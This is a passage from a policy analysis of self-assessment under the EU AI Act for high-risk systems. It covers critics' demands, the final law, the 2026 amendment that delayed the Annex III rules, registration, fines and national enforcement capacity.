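The study suggests that an audit requirement achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. It is poor evidence against outside auditors, because most employers in the study had published no audit to judge. The AI Act has a similar weakness in its exemption for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. But unlike the auditors in the study, a notified body examines far more than selection rates, deals with the provider instead of each employer, and can refuse a certificate.

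None of this evidence directly compares internal and outside assessment of the same AI systems. It gives some reason to expect that a well-resourced outside assessor with the power to test systems would catch careless or self-serving assessments, but much less reason to expect this of one who mainly reads the provider's documentation.

### Options in between

Article 43 already lets the Commission move selected uses to notified bodies by delegated act. This would put scarce assessors in the areas where mistakes do the most damage, such as asylum or policing. Choosing by area alone would be crude, since one hiring tool may rank fifty people a year and another five million. Haataja and Bryson raised the case of a start-up whose reach grows from 4 million people to 40 million while its intended purpose stays the same, and wanted the Act to clarify how the duties should grow. Scale could also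 determine who needs an outside assessor, although providers would then have a reason to undercount the people affected.

Random audits would be cheaper than outside assessment of every system. If an authority sent one self-assessed system in twenty to an outside assessor, at about €22,000 each, the cost would average about €1,100 per system on the market. Every provider would have to prepare for a possible audit. The authority could also choose the assessor and pay it from a common fund, which would remove the assessor's incentive to please the provider. But nineteen systems in twenty would still go without an outside check, and an audit after the sale could come too late for some applicants. Audits would deter careless self-assessment only if providers faced real penalties for it.

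Publishing the assessments, as EDRi asked, would require even fewer assessors. Haataja and Bryson expected the EU database to become a key means of public oversight, read by researchers, journalists and competitors. CIPL worried about exposing sensitive business information and about people learning to game the systems. Both risks are real for source code or the exact features that raise a candidate's score, but much smaller for a table of error rates for men and women, which is also what a rejected applicant or trade union would most want to see. However, published results are only as reliable as the tests behind them, and few outsiders could repeat those tests without access to the system.

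Civil-society groups could also take part in the audits. Haataja and Bryson noted that the proposal let companies build high-risk systems without involving the people affected. A disability organisation might know that a timed video interview disadvantages people who stammer, which a provider or certification company might not think to test. But such groups have few technical staff and could not take part in thousands of assessments. They would also need money and access to confidential material, and if the provider supplied both, they would start to have the conflict of interest that critics see in providers and notified bodies. They could probably contribute more by helping to design the tests for a whole category, such as hiring tools, and by joining a small number of audits that a public authority selects and pays for.

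## What became of the critique in the law and its enforcement?

The critics failed to overturn the rule they had attacked. The Commission proposed internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it three years later in nearly the same words. The CV-ranking firm will assess its own tool under the Act, as it would have under the first draft.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It rewrote much of the proposal but left internal control unchanged. It also let biometric providers that follow standards keep their choice between internal control and a notified body. Parliament added a condition that would have required a provider to use a notified body if the provider itself thought the system needed one, but the final Act does not include it.

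One smaller change narrowed self-assessment and another widened it. The 2021 draft placed police tools that detect emotions under law enforcement, so their providers would have assessed them without a notified body. The final Act puts emotion recognition under biometrics, where a provider that has not applied standards needs a notified body. The draft would also have made the assessment of banks' own credit-scoring systems part of banking supervision, but the final Act leaves it to internal control.

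Parliament pushed harder on classification. Under its 2023 position, a provider that thought its Annex III system posed no significant risk would have had to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have had three months to object. The provider could have launched the system in the meantime, but would have risked a fine if it had misclassified the system. In the final negotiations, this procedure became the self-declared exemption in Article 6(3).

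### What the critics gained instead

Most of the gains concern deployers and the people their systems affect. Parliament's position on impact assessments came close to what EDRi had asked for. Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems would have had to carry out an assessment, seek the views of affected groups, and refrain from using the system if they could not find a way to reduce the harms.

Article 27 of the final Act is much narrower. It requires an assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-ranking tool must do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. Deployers covered by the article don't have to consult anyone affected, and a bad result does not oblige them to stop.

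The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority using a template from the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027.

The registration duty in Article 49 also leaves out private employers, since the only deployers it covers are public authorities. An applicant could therefore find out from the register that a ministry uses the CV-ranking tool, but not that a supermarket chain does. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, so outsiders cannot scrutinise some of the uses that worried EDRi most.

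Article 85 lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. Parliament had wanted complainants to learn the outcome and to be able to challenge the authority in court. The final Act only requires authorities to take complaints into account when they plan and carry out their work.

Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision and the main grounds for it. The explanation is useful for contesting a single rejection but is a poor way to find discrimination, because an applicant who learns that the tool ranked her 46th still does not know how it ranks women in general.

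Access Now's request for data protection authorities to supervise the Act succeeded in part. For policing, migration and justice, member states must appoint either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. They can assign hiring tools to a different regulator.

### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament announced in *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply.

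| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. According to Marcelin (2026), in the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The European Parliament and Council also blamed late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

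In 2021, EDRi and Access Now complained that the standards bodies would have too much influence over the Act's requirements. Those bodies finished their work late, which affected when the Act would apply.

The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that standards and other support were ready, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed instead. If the standards are delayed again, the CV-ranking firm will have to assess its tool in December 2027 without them.

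Many tools may never go through the procedure. Under Article 111, the rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. The CV-ranking firm could launch in November 2027 and sell the same design to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, but the firm would be the first to judge whether an update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

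The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Tech Policy Press that this creates an incentive to launch before the deadline, especially for the riskier systems, which carry the most obligations. The incentive also existed under the original dates, but the amendment gave providers another sixteen months to act on it.

EDRi, Access Now and seven other organisations asked Parliament to reject the deal. In their joint analysis, *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they objected to the delay, the special treatment of machinery and the weaker transparency rules, and warned that companies would now treat implementation as a second chance to lobby. They welcomed the survival of impact assessments, but feared that deployers would avoid the work by using a new option to cross-refer to data protection assessments. None of their ten numbered complaints concerns internal control. Five years after its submission, EDRi had shifted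 its campaign almost entirely to which systems count as high-risk and what the public can find out about them.

Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, many of which use AI for credit scoring, welcomed the extra time. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She and EDRi want opposite things from the law, but both doubt that the amendment simplified it. Raposo's description is fair for internal control, because a provider of an Annex III system must follow the same procedure as before, only later.

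### The register and "self-regulation" again

The sharpest dispute over the amendment was about the Commission's proposal to drop the registration requirement for providers that declare their own Annex III systems not to be high-risk. These providers would still have had to document their reasons, but an authority that did not know about a system would have been unlikely to ask for that documentation.

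In February 2026, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to the legislators in protest. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), which presents the letter, warned that the change risked turning the Act into "a form of self-regulation". EDRi had made the same charge against internal control in 2021, but it fits better here, because under the Commission's plan a provider could have left the high-risk regime on its own judgement without telling anyone. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies also advised against the change. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry largely welcomed it.

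The critics mostly won. Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register but dropped the provider's grounds and the countries of sale from the entry. The Commission had estimated that abolishing registration would save a company about €100, so shortening the entry must save less. The benefit to companies seems too small to make up for the loss to researchers and regulators.

The database is also late. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027.

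### What missing standards mean for face recognition

Providers of biometric systems cannot use internal control while the standards are missing. If the rules started today, every provider of a face-recognition system would therefore need an outside assessor, a side effect of the delay that EDRi might welcome.

The quality management standard does not change this, because the option depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as data governance and accuracy, while quality management comes under Article 17. The new standard could help the CV-ranking firm with the first step of the self-assessment, but it won't specify how many errors the tool is allowed to make.

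Once the Commission has cited a full set of standards in the Official Journal, biometric providers that follow it can assess themselves. The Commission could still block part of this self-assessment by citing a standard with a restriction. Its power to move systems to notified bodies by delegated act covers only points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which exclude biometrics, so permanently ending self-assessment for biometric providers would take another change to the Act.

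### What stands behind a self-assessment

Once the rules apply, a market surveillance authority will be able to examine much more than the declaration of conformity. Under Article 74 it can obtain the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. EU market surveillance law lets it inspect premises unannounced.

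Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a provider's claim to an exemption must evaluate the system. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider has to bring it into compliance by a deadline. The Act provides for a fine if the provider misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to get around the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake, or can pass one off as honest, only has to comply late, so a firm with plausible paperwork risks fairly little by claiming a doubtful exemption.

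Authorities are supposed to use the EU database to decide which exemptions to check, and the shorter entries will give them less information.

Article 77 of the 2024 Act let equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request a provider's documentation directly. Under the amendment, they must make the request through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. Bodies with direct powers under other laws keep those powers. EDRi and its allies expect the extra step to cause delays and weaken independent oversight.

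Article 77 also lets an equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system if the documentation does not show whether someone has broken equality law. This power may matter more than access to documents. An equality body could use it to find out whether the CV-ranking tool marks down women with career gaps. The body would bring the knowledge of discrimination that EDRi thought providers lacked, but only after the tool was on sale.

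The maximum fine for a provider that breaches its obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a CV-ranking firm with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. The amendment extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which EDRi and its allies describe as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. For a company just below the turnover threshold, the maximum fell from €15 million to about €4.5 million. That is still a large fine, but a provider will also consider how likely an authority is to check.

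### Who will do the checking?

No EU-wide total of designated authorities, notified bodies or inspectors seems to be public. Early in 2026, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had yet to designate their enforcement bodies. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July, they did not say how many of these bodies were still missing. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the Annex III rules start.

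*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the staffing of the EU unit that evaluates frontier models. National authorities, not this unit, will check hiring tools in most cases.

The amendment is meant to relieve the shortage of notified bodies. Bodies already designated under the product laws in Section A of Annex I may assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws before they are designated under the AI Act, if they have shown that they meet certain requirements of the Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The legislators described this as an 18-month arrangement from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the Annex I rules start. The arrangement does not cover biometric systems, even though their providers may be the first to need an outside assessor.

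### The enforcement record so far

As of December 2026, no provider has had to carry out an assessment under internal control, so nobody can yet say how honestly providers will do these assessments or how often authorities will disagree with the results.

The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but not Section 5, which contains Articles 43 and 49 and has applied since 2 August 2026. Henning pointed out that companies might therefore already have to register their systems. The better reading is that they do not, because Articles 43 and 49 have no systems to cover until Sections 1 and 3 apply. Section 1 contains Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, and Section 3 contains Article 16, which obliges providers to have their systems assessed and registered.

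National authorities and the Commission have begun preparing for enforcement. They discussed market surveillance and conformity assessment at the AI Board on 17 September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), and member states compared their experience of market surveillance at another Board meeting in November.

Recent news about enforcement concerns general-purpose models, which come under a different part of the Act from high-risk systems. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties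 for these models also rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.
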